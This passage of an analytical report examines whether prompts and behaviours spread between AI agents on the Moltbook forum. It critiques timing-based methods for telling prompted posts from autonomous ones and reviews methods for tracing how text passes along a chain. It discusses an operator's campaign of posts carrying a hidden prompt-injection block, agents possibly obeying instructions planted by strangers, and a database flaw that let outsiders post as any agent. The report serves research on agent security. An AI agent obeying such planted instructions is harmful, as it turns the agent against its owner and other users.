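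The campaigns also show how easily one operator can change the measured share of injections. Riegler and Gautam's sample ended on the day of the campaigns but contained only 60 posts by thehackerman, and no other account in it had more than 16 duplicates, so it must have missed roughly 1,800 of the posts with the hidden block. Adding them would raise the share of injections from 2.6% to about 11% with no change in how many instructions agents had read or obeyed.

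10a Labs says it measured agents' exposure to posts and did not try to measure whether the posts compromised the agents. Under the stricter definition of exposure in this report, it measured what was available for agents to read.

### "Fundamentally ambiguous"

In *Flash Brief: Emergent Adversarial and Coordinated Behavior on MOLTBOOK*, the Network Contagion Research Institute, an American group that studies online manipulation, examined about 47,000 posts from Moltbook's first three days. According to Li, the institute concluded that the attribution of posts to humans or AI was "fundamentally ambiguous", because people could influence what appeared on the site through several channels that its design couldn't close. The Center for AI Safety similarly held that although Moltbook's credential check linked an agent to an owner, a post could still come from the agent, a prankster or an owner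 prompting the agent to be shocking.

Li objects that the Institute treated the difficulty as a conclusion rather than a problem to solve. His own method uses the timing of posts and needs at least five posts from an account. In his data, 82.4% of accounts had fewer, so his analysis could not resolve the ambiguity for them.

Other records could have settled many of the disputed cases on Moltbook, so "fundamentally" is right about the public posts but too strong about the platform as a whole. If the provider's log contains a model response with the same words just before a disputed post appeared, a model wrote the post. A person or a script probably wrote it if complete logs from the agent's provider contain no such response. The owner's chat history and configuration would show whether a person had asked for the post, and the platform's log would show whether it came from the agent's usual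 address.

These records show both who composed a text and who decided to pass it on, which the word "authorship" can conflate. The decision to pass it on matters more for a claim of autonomous propagation. A model may have written every word of a manifesto because its owner typed "write something terrifying about humans and post it".

### When missing evidence counts

Agents can pass text to one another without any public report of it. The absence of reports is evidence against spread only to the extent that someone would have found the spread and reported it publicly. Suppose an investigator initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain prompt is spreading. If a search would detect and report real spread 90% of the time, finding no report should lower that estimate to about 1%. If a search would do so only 5% of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 9.5%, and if nobody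 is looking, it should stay at 10%.

Several moderate obstacles together can reduce the chance of a published finding to one in twenty. Suppose the relevant logs cover half of the agents, somebody searches them half the time, a search identifies the text four times in five, and the holder publishes one finding in four. The product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.05. Publication is a real obstacle. Collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, written by outsiders, reports about 18,000 posts by agents on a public wiki and expresses the belief that OpenAI had already noticed them and said nothing.

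Some absences are evidence even without private logs. A prompt that spread widely on Moltbook by making agents repost it word for word would leave thousands of matching posts, so finding none in a nearly complete archive is good evidence against an outbreak of that kind. It is little evidence against a chain of three agents or a prompt that changes its wording at each hop, and no evidence against spread by private message. It also doesn't rule out agents that save a text without posting it, though these could pass it on only through some other channel.

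In an individual case, the significance of a missing record depends on who failed to produce it. An owner who claims that their agent caught a persona from another agent has the memory files and could show the relevant lines. If the owner refuses without giving a reason, the claim becomes somewhat less likely. An outside researcher's failure to produce a provider's log isn't evidence either way, because the researcher never had it. Nor is a company's failure to produce a log that it deleted on its normal schedule before anyone asked.

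The same applies to evidence of human involvement. A finding of "no sign of human prompting" supports autonomy if the investigator read the owner's messages and the agent's instructions, but not if they read only the forum, since owners don't normally prompt their agents in public.

### Reasons for withholding logs, and partial remedies

Privacy is a serious reason for keeping logs closed. An agent that handles someone's email sends much of that email to the model, so the log needed to prove a hop may also contain medical letters, passwords and messages from people who never consented. Removing names isn't always enough, because the surrounding messages can identify the owner. Security is another reason, since a log may contain a working payload that another attacker could reuse.

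Companies also have commercial reasons to stay silent. Edwards notes that Anthropic and OpenAI could look for OpenClaw accounts and cut them off, but doing so might alienate some of their most enthusiastic paying customers. Publishing evidence that those customers' agents had obeyed strangers could be just as unwelcome and might invite lawsuits. A forum that advertises itself as a society of autonomous agents has little to gain from showing how many of its posts people typed. These motives are a reason not to treat a company's silence as evidence that no outbreak occurred, though they don't show that the company is hiding one.

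A company can let outside investigators read its logs under a confidentiality agreement instead of publishing them, as one company has already tried after one of the 2026 incidents. If the investigators choose their own searches and can publish without needing the company's approval, readers can give some weight to a report that they found nothing. When the company selects the extracts, a chain in them can still prove that spread occurred, but the absence of one proves very little.

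A provider could also answer narrow questions about its logs without sharing them. An investigator would supply a suspect string, and the provider would report how many contexts contained it, how many agents then wrote it out, and in how many of those cases a person had asked for it. Two providers could compare hashes of the string and the times it appeared to trace a chain that crosses from one company's model to the other's. This works best for exact copies. Hashes of short overlapping passages would catch light rewording but miss a persona with no fixed wording.

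Records may be deleted before a dispute over access is settled, which can take months, so an investigator should first ask the holders to preserve them. Owners can help with little effort by keeping dated copies of their agents' memory files. *MoltGraph* (2026) crawls Moltbook continuously to build a dataset that tracks interactions and visibility over time, which it describes as previously missing for the detection of coordinated agents. A crawler like this can save a post before its author deletes it and show how prominent it was, but only the platform or the model provider can show which agents read it.

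## Separating prompted from unprompted posts on Moltbook

Moltbook opened to outside agents on 28 January 2026. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, said that AI had written all of its code. People could read the forum, but only AI agents were supposed to post. Its best-known content soon included posts about consciousness, manifestos against humanity, talk of a secret language, and a religion called Crustafarianism, whose symbols were crustaceans and moulting. Elon Musk described the forum as "the very early stages of the singularity".

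On 31 January, researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone could read and change Moltbook's database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that about 17,000 owners had 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. The database also held every agent's access key, and Wiz was able to edit an existing post. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, found the same flaw independently. According to Li, the news site 404 Media reported that outsiders could use it to post as any agent. Moltbook had fixed the flaw by 01:00 UTC on 1 February, but nobody can be sure that earlier posts came from the agents named on them.

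The ownership figures don't establish Wiz's conclusion, repeated by Fortune (2026), that Moltbook was "largely humans operating fleets of bots", because an owner can leave a hundred agents alone or dictate every post of a single one. The average of 88 agents per owner is also unrepresentative of the accounts that posted. For the first ten days, Li counted 22,020 active agents and 18,651 owner accounts, or about 1.2 agents per owner. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) covers the forum until 9 March and reports 106,916 accounts on X (formerly Twitter) linked to agents, of which only eight had more than one agent. It concludes that there were no bot farms. But 71% of those X accounts had neither a picture nor a description, and one person can open many such accounts, so the number of people involved remains unknown.

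### Measuring how regularly an account posts

Li tried to separate prompted from unprompted accounts by their timing. The heartbeat was at first set to four hours or more, so an agent left to itself should post at fairly even intervals, while a person prompting it at odd moments would disturb the rhythm. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the intervals between an account's posts divided by their mean.

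Suppose one agent's posts come at intervals of 4.0, 4.2, 3.9, 4.1 and 3.8 hours. The mean is 4.0 hours and the standard deviation about 0.14, so the coefficient of variation is about 0.04. Another agent's intervals are 0.5, 11, 0.5, 7 and 1 hours. The mean is also 4.0 hours, but the standard deviation is about 4.28 and the coefficient about 1.07. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous, accounts above 1.0 as human-influenced, and those in between as unclear. Under this rule, the first agent counts as autonomous and the second as human-influenced.

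The data ran to 10 February and covered 226,938 posts and 55,932 agents. Li left comments out of the measure, because agents can also comment immediately when mentioned, and dropped intervals shorter than a second as duplicates. Only 9,838 accounts had the five posts needed to be included.

| Coefficient of variation | Li's reading | Accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Autonomous | 584 | 5.9% |
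| 0.3 to 0.5 | Autonomous | 926 | 9.4% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| 1.0 to 2.0 | Human-influenced | 3,722 | 37.8% |
| Above 2.0 | Human-influenced | 1,665 | 16.9% |

Of the classifiable accounts, 15.3% posted regularly and 54.8% posted irregularly. The irregular accounts make up under 10% of all the agents in the data, and inferring human influence from irregular posting requires separate evidence. These figures therefore don't show that people ran more than half of Moltbook.

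### Automated accounts with irregular timing

The heartbeat makes an agent check the forum but doesn't require it to post. Suppose an agent wakes exactly every four hours and posts with probability *p* each time. Over a long run, the coefficient of variation of the intervals between its posts is √(1 − *p*). If it posts on half of its visits, the coefficient is 0.71, which is in the unclear range. It has to post on more than three-quarters of its visits to be classified as autonomous, even if its owner never intervenes.

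Posting several times per visit raises the coefficient further. An agent that publishes three posts one minute apart every time it wakes has repeating intervals of 1, 1 and 238 minutes. Its coefficient is about 1.4, so it would count as human-influenced.

Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived copies of Moltbook's instructions and found that the schedule also changed on 5 February, from a check-in every four hours to one every 30 minutes. This was in the middle of the period that Li analysed, but Li's paper assumes a four-hour cycle throughout. An agent that followed its instructions perfectly and posted at every heartbeat, for five days on the old schedule and five on the new, would have 30 intervals of four hours and 240 of half an hour, giving a coefficient of variation of 1.24.

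Owners can disturb the timing without prompting anything. If an agent posts every 30 minutes from a laptop that is open for eight hours a day, the long gap each night raises its coefficient to about 2.6. Even researchers who want a steady schedule have trouble keeping one. For *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), a team ran its own agents on Moltbook on a 20-minute timer and got about 400 sessions per agent in a week, instead of the 504 that an uninterrupted schedule would have given. When a session ran into server or rate limits, the team restarted it by hand, sometimes at a different frequency.

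Irregular timing alone is weak evidence of a person at the keyboard. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the forum's 100 most active agents still running in early March had irregular timing. Most of them acted in rapid bursts with idle periods in between, and the most active one had a median interval of 0.012 seconds over 58,995 posts and comments, which is faster than any person could type. This isn't a direct test of Li's classification, since they counted comments as well as posts and set the threshold for "irregular" at 0.7.

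The opposite error is just as easy to produce. A person can write fifty posts and have a script publish one every four hours, and the account will look almost perfectly autonomous. Li acknowledges that operators could schedule their prompts this way, but argues that they would lose flexibility. They lose very little if they put the instruction in the agent's configuration, because the heartbeat then delivers the posts on time.

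Four accounts fit neither of Li's categories. EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone wrote 131,399 comments, nearly all on 5 February, which made up 32% of all comments in the data up to that date. When two of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between them was 12 seconds. Li infers that a single person ran all four by script. This is plausible, although the comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts, and Li acknowledges that there may have been several operators. Either way, the commenting was automated, and one or more people had apparently decided to do it. The timing measure doesn't cover this campaign because it excludes comments.

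Even a correct classification wouldn't show who chose to pass a text on. If an owner types "go and post something" and the agent publishes a line it read on the forum that morning, the timing looks human-influenced, but the agent passed the line on autonomously.

### The shutdown as a test

Li had no set of accounts known to be prompted or unprompted, so relied mainly on an unplanned outage to validate the method. Moltbook went offline after the security breach, for about 44 hours according to the paper, and had reset every agent's login when it came back on 3 February. If prompted and unprompted agents really differ, they might return at different times. The paper gives two descriptions of what happened.

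| | In the introduction and discussion | In the results |
|---|---|---|
| Who returned first | Irregular accounts | Heartbeat agents |
| Evidence | 87.7% of authors who posted in the first six hours were irregular | 47.9% of authors were regular on 3–6 February, against 9.2% just before the shutdown |
| Explanation | Regular agents had to wait until their owners noticed and logged them in again | Heartbeat agents needed no manual reconfiguration and resumed before people re-engaged |

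Both percentages could be correct, since one covers six hours and the other four days, but the explanations contradict each other. Li treats each explanation as support for the method, but if either order of return would have confirmed the method, the shutdown did not test it.

The explanation in the left-hand column fits the reset better, because every agent needed a person to log it in. At most, this shows that some owners were paying more attention than others. An attentive owner may renew the login within the hour and then let the agent run on its timer, so the posts may still have been unprompted.

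Li compares the 87.7% with 36.9% irregular "overall", but the overall figure in the same paper is 54.8%. The 36.9% is close to the 36.8% in the paper's first version, which suggests that Li did not update the comparison.

A more serious problem is that the shutdown itself may have created the irregularity. An agent that posted every four hours for a week, apart from one gap of 44 hours, would have 31 intervals of four hours and one of 44, giving a coefficient of 1.33. Li describes a filter for intervals shorter than a second but none for this gap. If the gap stayed in, nearly every agent on the four-hour schedule that posted both before and after the shutdown would count as human-influenced, including any that returned in the first six hours. This would also help to explain why only 15.3% of accounts were regular over the whole period, compared with 47.9% on 3–6 February and 39.3% on 7–10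 February.

The dates of the outage don't quite fit either. The paper says it began at 17:35 UTC on 31 January and ended at 13:25 on 3 February, 68 hours later. A start on 1 February, the date Li gives elsewhere in the paper, would make it 44 hours. But the paper also counts 101 comments by the four busiest accounts on 2 February, when the forum was supposedly offline whichever start date is right, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found a spike in activity on 1 and 2 February. The forum may have been partly up, or the timestamps may be wrong.

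### What changed between the two versions

Li published a first version dated 7 February and a longer one dated 12 February. In the first, the timing classes were slightly associated with other signs of human involvement. The share of agents whose owner had no Twitter followers rose from 18.3% among the most regular accounts to 28.5% among the least regular, and promotional or task-like wording also became more common. The association between timing and owners' followers was weak, with a Cramér's V of 0.11 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). Li nevertheless presented the agreement as validation in that version, arguing that timing would show no systematic relationship with content or owners if it were picking up only random variation.

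In the second version, the relationship disappeared. Cramér's V was 0.04 for both content and ownership, and neither result was statistically significant. By the first version's reasoning, that should count against the method. Li instead describes the signals as separate dimensions of human influence and bases the argument mainly on the shutdown. The signals may well be separate, since an owner can order advertising at regular intervals. The second version also used a cruder measure of content, based on matching phrases, which could have missed a real link. But a signal that doesn't correlate with the others needs strong evidence from another source, and the shutdown can't provide it.

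The share of regular accounts also fell from 26.5% to 15.3%, and the share of irregular ones rose from 36.8% to 54.8%. Li attributes this to the exclusion of comments and the longer period. Raising the minimum number of posts from three in the first version to five probably contributed too, because it made it easier for an account to be classed as irregular. Three posts have only two intervals, and with the formula used in the examples above, two intervals can never give a coefficient greater than 1.0. (The other common formula, which divides by one less than the number of intervals, allows up to 1.41.) The same account could therefore change category depending on how many posts an investigator requires.

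Li states most of the paper's limits openly. The paper has no labelled examples of prompted and unprompted posts, and Li proposes controlled experiments in which researchers know which agents people are prompting. In an author's note, Li explains that the work took under three weeks, relied heavily on AI tools and may contain errors. Li also says there that Moltbook had largely wound down by 6 February, but Zerhoudi and colleagues recorded the peak of 33,790 active agents on 11 February. The code and derived data are public, so anyone could recompute the table without the shutdown gap and with separate figures for before and after the schedule change.

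### Later studies

*Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) is the closest to a replication of Li's study. It applied Li's cut-off of 1.0 to 10,659 agents that could be matched to their owners and classified 20.1% as human-influenced, compared with 54.8% in Li's study. Some of that difference may come from the choice of agents or from how each study handled accounts with few posts. A second test, which flagged agents that met at least three of four timing criteria, gave 8.8%. The paper uses these tests only to check that its main results hold without the flagged agents, which is a sensible use for a rough filter. It concludes that posting on Moltbook was predominantly automated.

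That conclusion is compatible with Wiz's finding about owners, and even with heavy human influence on content, because "automated" describes how a post gets published. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), a later study of identity claims on the forum, includes no check that its accounts were non-human and limits its findings to text that reads as agent-like. The busiest poster in the data published 6,384 posts in 15 days, which points to automation.

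Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, instead looked for timing that a person could not produce. On the forum's first night, for example, an agent called Dominus published a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one, a rate of about 1,400 characters a second. This is better evidence than a coefficient of variation because it concerns a specific pair of comments, requires no assumption about the heartbeat and is hard to explain without software.

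Such timing signatures rule out a person typing the comments into the forum live. They don't rule out all human puppeteering, although Lewis says they do, because a person could still have submitted prepared text through a script or told the agent what position to argue. Dominus wrote that its owner gives it autonomy and tells it to "figure it out", but only the owner's messages could confirm that.

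Researchers could test Li's method directly and cheaply by running a few dozen agents on their own accounts, leaving half to their timers, having volunteers prompt the other half whenever they like, and keeping every log. Sorting the agents by coefficient of variation would then show how often the method mistakes prompted agents for unprompted ones, and the reverse. Suppose that 80% of prompted agents and 50% of unprompted ones had irregular timing. Someone who began with even odds that an account was prompted should then raise that estimate to only about 62% on learning that its timing is irregular.

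### Six themes and their first posters

Li's best-known result concerns the stories that made Moltbook famous. For each of six themes, Li searched for the earliest post or comment containing certain keywords, looked up the timing of the account that wrote it, and compared how common the theme was before the shutdown and after the restart.

| Theme | Timing of the first poster | Fall in the theme's share after the restart | Verdict in the second version |
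|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human |
| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Human |
| Hostility to humans | In between (0.88) | 7.2-fold | Human |
| "My human" | Too few posts to classify | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the platform |
| Secret language | Too few posts to classify | 1.6-fold | Unclear |

The first version traced three of the six themes to accounts with signs of human involvement, and the second version traced four, adding hostility to humans. That theme's first poster had the same coefficient in both versions, 0.881, but Li had changed the rule. In the first version, Li called a theme human-seeded only if the first poster's coefficient was above 1.0. In the second, Li also counted a theme if its share of posts fell by more than half after the restart.

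A falling share is poor evidence of where a theme came from. The second version added about 135,000 posts from the days after 5 February, and over half of all ordinary posts in the enlarged data contained promotional language, compared with about a fifth before. With so much advertising, the share of any other topic would shrink even if agents wrote about it as often as before. Li also explains similar falls in different ways. The phrase "my human" fell more than three of the four themes attributed to people did, but Li attributes its fall to a disruption of the platform's own suggestions.

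Li stresses that none of the six themes began with a clearly autonomous account, but only four of the first posters had enough posts for their timing to be classified. Since 15.3% of classifiable accounts were regular, four picked at random would include no regular accounts about 51% of the time and at least three irregular ones about 39% of the time. One would expect this result if the first posters were ordinary accounts, so it doesn't link irregular timing with viral stories.

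The earliest keyword match is not necessarily the origin of a theme, either. The search for hostility to humans included the words "humans are", which can also begin a favourable sentence. The keywords for consciousness included "existence" and "awareness", and the earliest post that matched was about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Li considers it too sophisticated for an untrained system and more like careful human writing, but language models are trained systems and produce such essays easily. The post appeared at 19:25 UTC on 28 January. An hour later, in what Lewis identifies as the seventh post on the site, Dominus asked the forum whether it was experiencing anything or just executing instructions. With so few posts on the site, the order of the two may be due to chance, and Dominus may have read the earlier post or arrived at the subject independently.

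Even if a person wrote the first post on every theme, that would not show how the themes spread. Li found 14,783 posts and comments about consciousness, 88% of them new posts rather than replies, and takes this as a sign of broadcasting rather than conversation. But agents on Moltbook mostly came across each other through the feed, so an agent that picked up the subject there could well have started a new thread. So could an owner who liked the subject, or a model that tends to raise it anyway.

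Crustafarianism would be the most interesting theme to follow up because its founding post invited others to join, announcing that the church was open and that 63 seats for prophets remained. A person may well have written the post as a joke. Even so, if an agent read it, took a seat without its owner telling it to, and recruited another agent that did the same, the religion spread between agents for two hops. If owners told their agents to sign up, it did not spread this way. Moltbook's request logs and the owners' messages to their agents could help show which happened.

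## Tracing a case to its source

Showing that one agent got Crustafarianism from another takes separate evidence from showing who wrote its founding post. Similarly, Ben published the sentence about the light after Ada did, but could have got it somewhere else. Researchers have already traced text that people passed on by photocopier and on Facebook. Most of their methods carry over to agents, with the same weaknesses.

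### Dates and copied errors

The simplest method is to treat the author of the earliest copy found as the source, but this fails if the original was private or has been deleted. In *Information Evolution in Social Networks*, Adamic, Lento and colleagues (2014) studied texts that Facebook users copied and pasted into their status updates. One chain letter appeared on Facebook from November 2008, but only in fragments, because status updates were too short for the whole text. The fragments probably came from emailed copies, so even somebody with every Facebook post would have named the wrong source. On Moltbook, the original could be in an owner's private chat with an agent.

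Copied errors are better evidence of a connection. Bennett, Li and Ma (2003), in *Chain Letters and Evolutionary Histories*, compared 33 versions of a chain letter that people spread between 1980 and 1995, mostly by photocopier. They think that when a copy became too faint to read, somebody retyped it and added new mistakes. In one group of letters, a sum of money had grown from $70,000 to $470,000 and a mention of St Jude had appeared. Neither change occurs outside that group, so its letters probably descend from a single retyped copy. Unfamiliar names and sums of money changed the most, since mistakes in them don't affect the meaning and go unnoticed. For the same reason, two people are unlikely to make the same mistake independently.

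A shared error shows that two texts have a common ancestor, but not that one came from the other. If Ada and Ben misspell a name the same way, both may have copied it from a third agent.

Shared wording is much weaker evidence when a template produces it. Some of the Facebook texts asked people to add their place of birth or zodiac sign, and many users independently produced identical versions. Templates were also very common on Moltbook. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combined ten public datasets covering 148,000 agents up to 28 February and found that 30.4% of posts had titles that occurred at least three times. More than half of all posts (57.2%) contained the machine-readable signature of mbc-20, a scheme for trading tokens on the forum. Agents published 356,389 of these posts on 9 February alone. Every post that uses the scheme has to include the signature, although it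 is long and odd enough to look like a copied error.

### Family trees of variants

With enough versions of a text, an investigator can try to work out which came from which. Bennett and colleagues began by measuring how much information each pair of letters shared. They used a compression program, which saves space by storing repeated material only once, to compress each letter alone and then the two together. If C(x) and C(y) are the compressed sizes of the two letters and C(xy) is their size when compressed together, their relatedness is

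(C(x) + C(y) − C(xy)) / C(xy)

Unrelated letters score 0, because compressing them together saves nothing, and identical letters score 1. For example, two letters that compress to 800 bytes each and 1,000 bytes together score 0.6. Software then built a tree from the scores for all the pairs. Bennett and colleagues had to decide by hand where the tree began, and had dates for only 14 of the letters.

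The tree almost perfectly grouped letters that had the same errors. One letter didn't fit, because it combined a story from later versions with a name and a sum of money from earlier ones. Somebody apparently had two versions to hand when writing it or a closely related letter. A tree gives each text only one parent, so it can't represent this kind of mixing. An agent that reads dozens of posts before writing its own could combine sources all the time.

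Adamic and colleagues had far more data, with over 460 million copies of 4,087 texts. They also knew who was friends with whom and when each person had posted. They compared each copy with the versions that the user's friends had posted earlier and chose the one that differed by the fewest characters as its parent, using the time between posts to break ties. This produced several trees for a text, because some sources had disappeared or were not posts by individual users. The method also treats a friend's post as the source whenever a friend posted first, even if the user got the text from an email. The estimates of how often people changed the wording were less reliable for texts that often appeared without an earlier post by a friend.

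The method works best when most copies are exact. One popular text said that nobody should die because they can't afford health care, and asked readers to post it as their status "for the rest of the day". People copied it and its variants exactly 89% of the time. When somebody changed the request to "the next 24 hours", later copies usually kept the change, which identified them as a branch of the tree. Across all the texts, four-word phrases from the middle of the most popular version survived in 70.2% of other versions, compared with 50.3% for the last four words. A closing line, such as the one about the light, is therefore a poor place to look for inherited wording.

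Language models can paraphrase a whole text at every hop. This removes the copied errors and leaves only a similarity in meaning, which independent re-emergence can also produce. Bennett and colleagues had a related problem when their measure, used to look for plagiarism, flagged two students' programming assignments as unusually alike. The students, who had been promised immunity, said they had only discussed how to approach the problem. Another weakness is that tree-building software will draw a tree for any set of texts, even ones that agents wrote independently.

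### Marker strings and reading logs

An investigator who expects a text to spread can plant a marker in it, such as the random string "kx7f2m9qw4tz". There are about 4.7 × 10¹⁸ strings of twelve lowercase letters and digits, so an agent that publishes this one almost certainly got it, directly or indirectly, from the marked text.

A marker that is the same for every reader identifies the original post but not the route the text took. Feng and colleagues, for example, could use the mbc-20 signature to find the scheme's posts automatically, but not to work out which agent had copied from which. A platform could instead show each reader a different marker. If Cleo then published the one that only Ben had received, the text must have passed through Ben. The platform would have to set this up in advance, so this method can't be used on old cases. A model that paraphrases the post will also tend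 to drop the marker, and an instruction to keep it would change the text under investigation.

A log of what Ben read is the best evidence of how the sentence reached Ben, but it may contain several possible sources. Ben may have read the sentence in Ada's post, in two other posts and in a message from Ben's owner. Any of these could be the source, or Ben may have used the sentence only after reading it several times.

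### Likeness and influence

Social scientists have long had the same difficulty with people, because friends resemble each other for reasons other than influence. In *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, Shalizi and Thomas (2010) illustrate it with the question parents ask their children about whether they would jump off a bridge if a friend did. They list six reasons Ian might jump after his friend Joey, three of which have close equivalents among agents.

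| Two friends | Two agents |
|---|---|
| Joey's example inspired Ian | Ben read Ada's post and copied it |
| A taste for thrills made them friends and made both of them jump | The same model and similar instructions led both to the same part of the forum and to the same sentence |
| The bridge was collapsing under both of them | The platform changed every agent's instructions |

Shalizi and Thomas prove that observation alone can't generally separate the first two explanations when the shared trait is hidden. Joey's jump is evidence that he likes thrills. Since friends tend to be alike, it is also evidence that Ian likes them and is more likely to jump. Joey's behaviour therefore predicts Ian's even if neither influences the other. To separate the explanations, a researcher needs either strong assumptions about how the process works or measurements of the traits that drive the behaviour or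 the friendships.

The same thing can happen on a forum where agents don't influence each other. Suppose half the agents run a model that produces the sentence about the light 40% of the time, and the other half run one that produces it 2% of the time. Each agent follows one other, and in 90% of cases the two run the same model. An agent will then produce the sentence about 35% of the time if the agent it follows has done so, and about 17% of the time if not. Following a carrier appears to double the risk, but the difference disappears when the comparison is limited to agents that run the same model.

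One well-known test for influence uses one-sided friendships. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, a stronger association in one direction seems to be a sign of influence. Shalizi and Thomas simulated 5,000 networks of 400 people who had no influence on each other, and about 77% of the networks still showed this asymmetry. The test could mislead in the same way on Moltbook, where it would be tempting to use because most interaction runs in one direction.

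In one respect, agents should be easier to study than people. Nobody can list everything that shapes a person's taste for thrills, but most of what shapes an agent's behaviour is its model, its instructions and its memory files, and an investigator could in principle obtain all three. Outsiders on Moltbook usually didn't even know which model an agent used. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that only 1.5% of agents named their model in their profile.

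### How far likeness can inflate an estimate

In *Distinguishing influence-based contagion from homophily-driven diffusion in dynamic networks*, Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan (2009) measured the size of the error in one large network. They followed 27.4 million users of Yahoo's instant messenger for five months after the launch of Yahoo! Go, a mobile service. In an early two-week period, users with at least one friend who had adopted the service were about nine times as likely to adopt it as randomly chosen users with no such friend.

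They then repeated the comparison with better-matched users. From 46 characteristics, including age, location, type of phone and pages viewed, they estimated how likely each user was to have a friend who had adopted the service. They paired each user who had such a friend with an equally likely user who didn't. The ninefold difference fell to about threefold. The usual methods had overstated influence by 300–700%, and similarity between friends explained more than half of the apparent contagion.

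Timing was also misleading evidence of contagion. Friends were much more likely to adopt within two days of each other than if adoption dates had been random, but friends who adopted at the same time were also more alike. For friends who adopted on the same day, comparison with random users overstated the contribution of influence by about 200%.

Aral and colleagues' corrected estimate, that influence accounts for 49.8% of adoption among users with an adopter friend, is an upper limit because they matched users only on the characteristics they recorded. Shalizi and Thomas also point out that any hidden similarity left after this matching still counts as contagion. Easley, Patacchini and colleagues (2020), in *Multidimensional diffusion processes in dynamic online networks*, matched users on preferences inferred from their earlier choices, which lowered the estimate of influence more than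 matching on observable characteristics did.

These percentages don't carry over to agents, but there is reason to expect a similar or larger error. Two agents can have the same model and nearly the same instructions, which would make them more alike than two friends on Yahoo, who had different brains and upbringings.

### When every agent's instructions change

On Moltbook, the shared cause was a set of instruction files that agents fetched from the site. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared 41 archived copies of these files and identified six changes between late January and early March. They measured behaviour for seven days before and after each change, but had only four days of data after the last one. Four of the changes coincided with large shifts in behaviour.

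| Date | Change | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 February | Limits on an agent's first 24 hours | First-day actions per new agent | 32.9 | 4.0 |
| 14 February | Ban on cryptocurrency promotion in the main community | Cryptocurrency posts there per day | 24,055 | 4,167 |
| 25 February | Puzzles to verify posts, and looser rules on following | Posts per day | 12,176 | 31,629 |
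| About 1 March | Rewritten heartbeat checklist | Posts per day | 33,868 | 17,616 |

Someone who saw only the posts could mistake such a shift for contagion, since thousands of agents began to behave differently at about the same time. The speed is a useful clue, because a behaviour that spreads from agent to agent normally starts with a few agents and builds up, whereas a new instruction reaches every agent on a 30-minute heartbeat within half an hour. An investigator should compare the start of any apparent outbreak with dated copies of the platform's instructions.

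Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard limits changed behaviour immediately while general advice had little effect. Cryptocurrency posts in the main community fell by 83% after the ban, but their share of all posts there fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%. If both figures cover the same posts, other posts fell by about 79%, so most of the drop in cryptocurrency posts was probably part of a general decline.

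The limits on new agents have a similar problem. Comments across the whole forum reached 2.2 million on one day between 4 and 6 February and dropped below 10,000 a day on 11 and 12 February, so new agents might have commented much less even without the limits. New agents were supposed to publish no more than three posts on their first day, but the average after the change was 3.57. Comparing new agents with older ones, which the limits didn't cover, would help show how much of the fall the limits caused.

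The study is stronger evidence that a powerful common cause shaped the agents' behavior than of how much effect each change had. Features such as the agents' flattering tone and uniform vocabulary stayed the same through all six changes, and Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute these to the models.

### Whether hostility spread through threads

Feng and colleagues report that conflict is contagious on Moltbook. They used a language model to label posts and comments as hostile if they were openly antagonistic towards another agent. Under hostile posts, 13.7% of comments were hostile, compared with 3.6% under other posts. Among replies to early comments, 25.9% were hostile if the early comment was hostile and 11.1% if it wasn't. As described, these comparisons don't control for the topic, the community or who wrote the posts and comments.

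In principle, topic alone could produce the difference. Suppose 10% of posts are on heated topics, where 13% of posts and 20% of comments are hostile whatever anyone else has said. On all other topics, 0.8% of posts and 2% of comments are hostile. If posts on all topics attract equal numbers of comments, 13.6% of comments under hostile posts will be hostile, compared with 3.6% of comments under other posts. These rates almost exactly match the published figures, even though the example assumes no contagion.

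Topics on Moltbook differed in toxicity, though perhaps not enough to fully explain why comments under toxic posts were more often toxic. Zerhoudi and colleagues sorted posts and comments into nine broad topics and classed 35.6% of the political ones as toxic, compared with 0.5% of those about technology. But politics made up only 0.3% of the total. By their figures, if comments always stayed on the post's topic and only the topic affected toxicity, about 5.8% of comments under toxic posts would be toxic, compared with 2.0% under other posts, a factor of just under three. In practice, comments often strayed from the topic, which would make the factor smaller. The factor in MoltNet is 3.8. The two papers use different labels, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that broad topics explain only part of the difference.

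Narrower subjects could explain more. MoltNet describes agents complaining that mbc-20 posts had flooded their communities, and a thread about a nuisance will attract complaints even if no agent reads the others' comments. Repeat commenters are another possible explanation. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that in 39.5% of threads with comments, a single agent other than the original poster wrote more than half of the comments. If one quarrelsome agent wrote an early comment and several later replies, its comments would look like contagion to anyone who didn't check the names.

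Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest that toxicity comes mainly from the commenters, because only 29.8% of toxic comments appeared under toxic posts. However, only 3.1% of all posts and comments were toxic, so if posts were toxic about as often as comments, random placement would have put about 3% of toxic comments under toxic posts. Toxic comments were therefore concentrated under toxic posts, much as MoltNet found for hostile comments.

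Some direct influence is quite likely, since a model that answers a hostile post has that post in its context. But even if every hostile reply were due to influence, hostility would probably not sustain itself this way. With 25.9% of replies to hostile comments being hostile, those comments would need to average nearly four replies each to produce more than one hostile reply apiece, and Feng and colleagues found that most received no replies.

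### Experiments that separate the explanations

Experiments avoid much of this difficulty, as *Evidence for complex contagion models of social contagion from observational data* notes about studies of people. If researchers randomly choose which agents read a text, those that read it and those that don't will be alike on average, including in ways nobody has measured.

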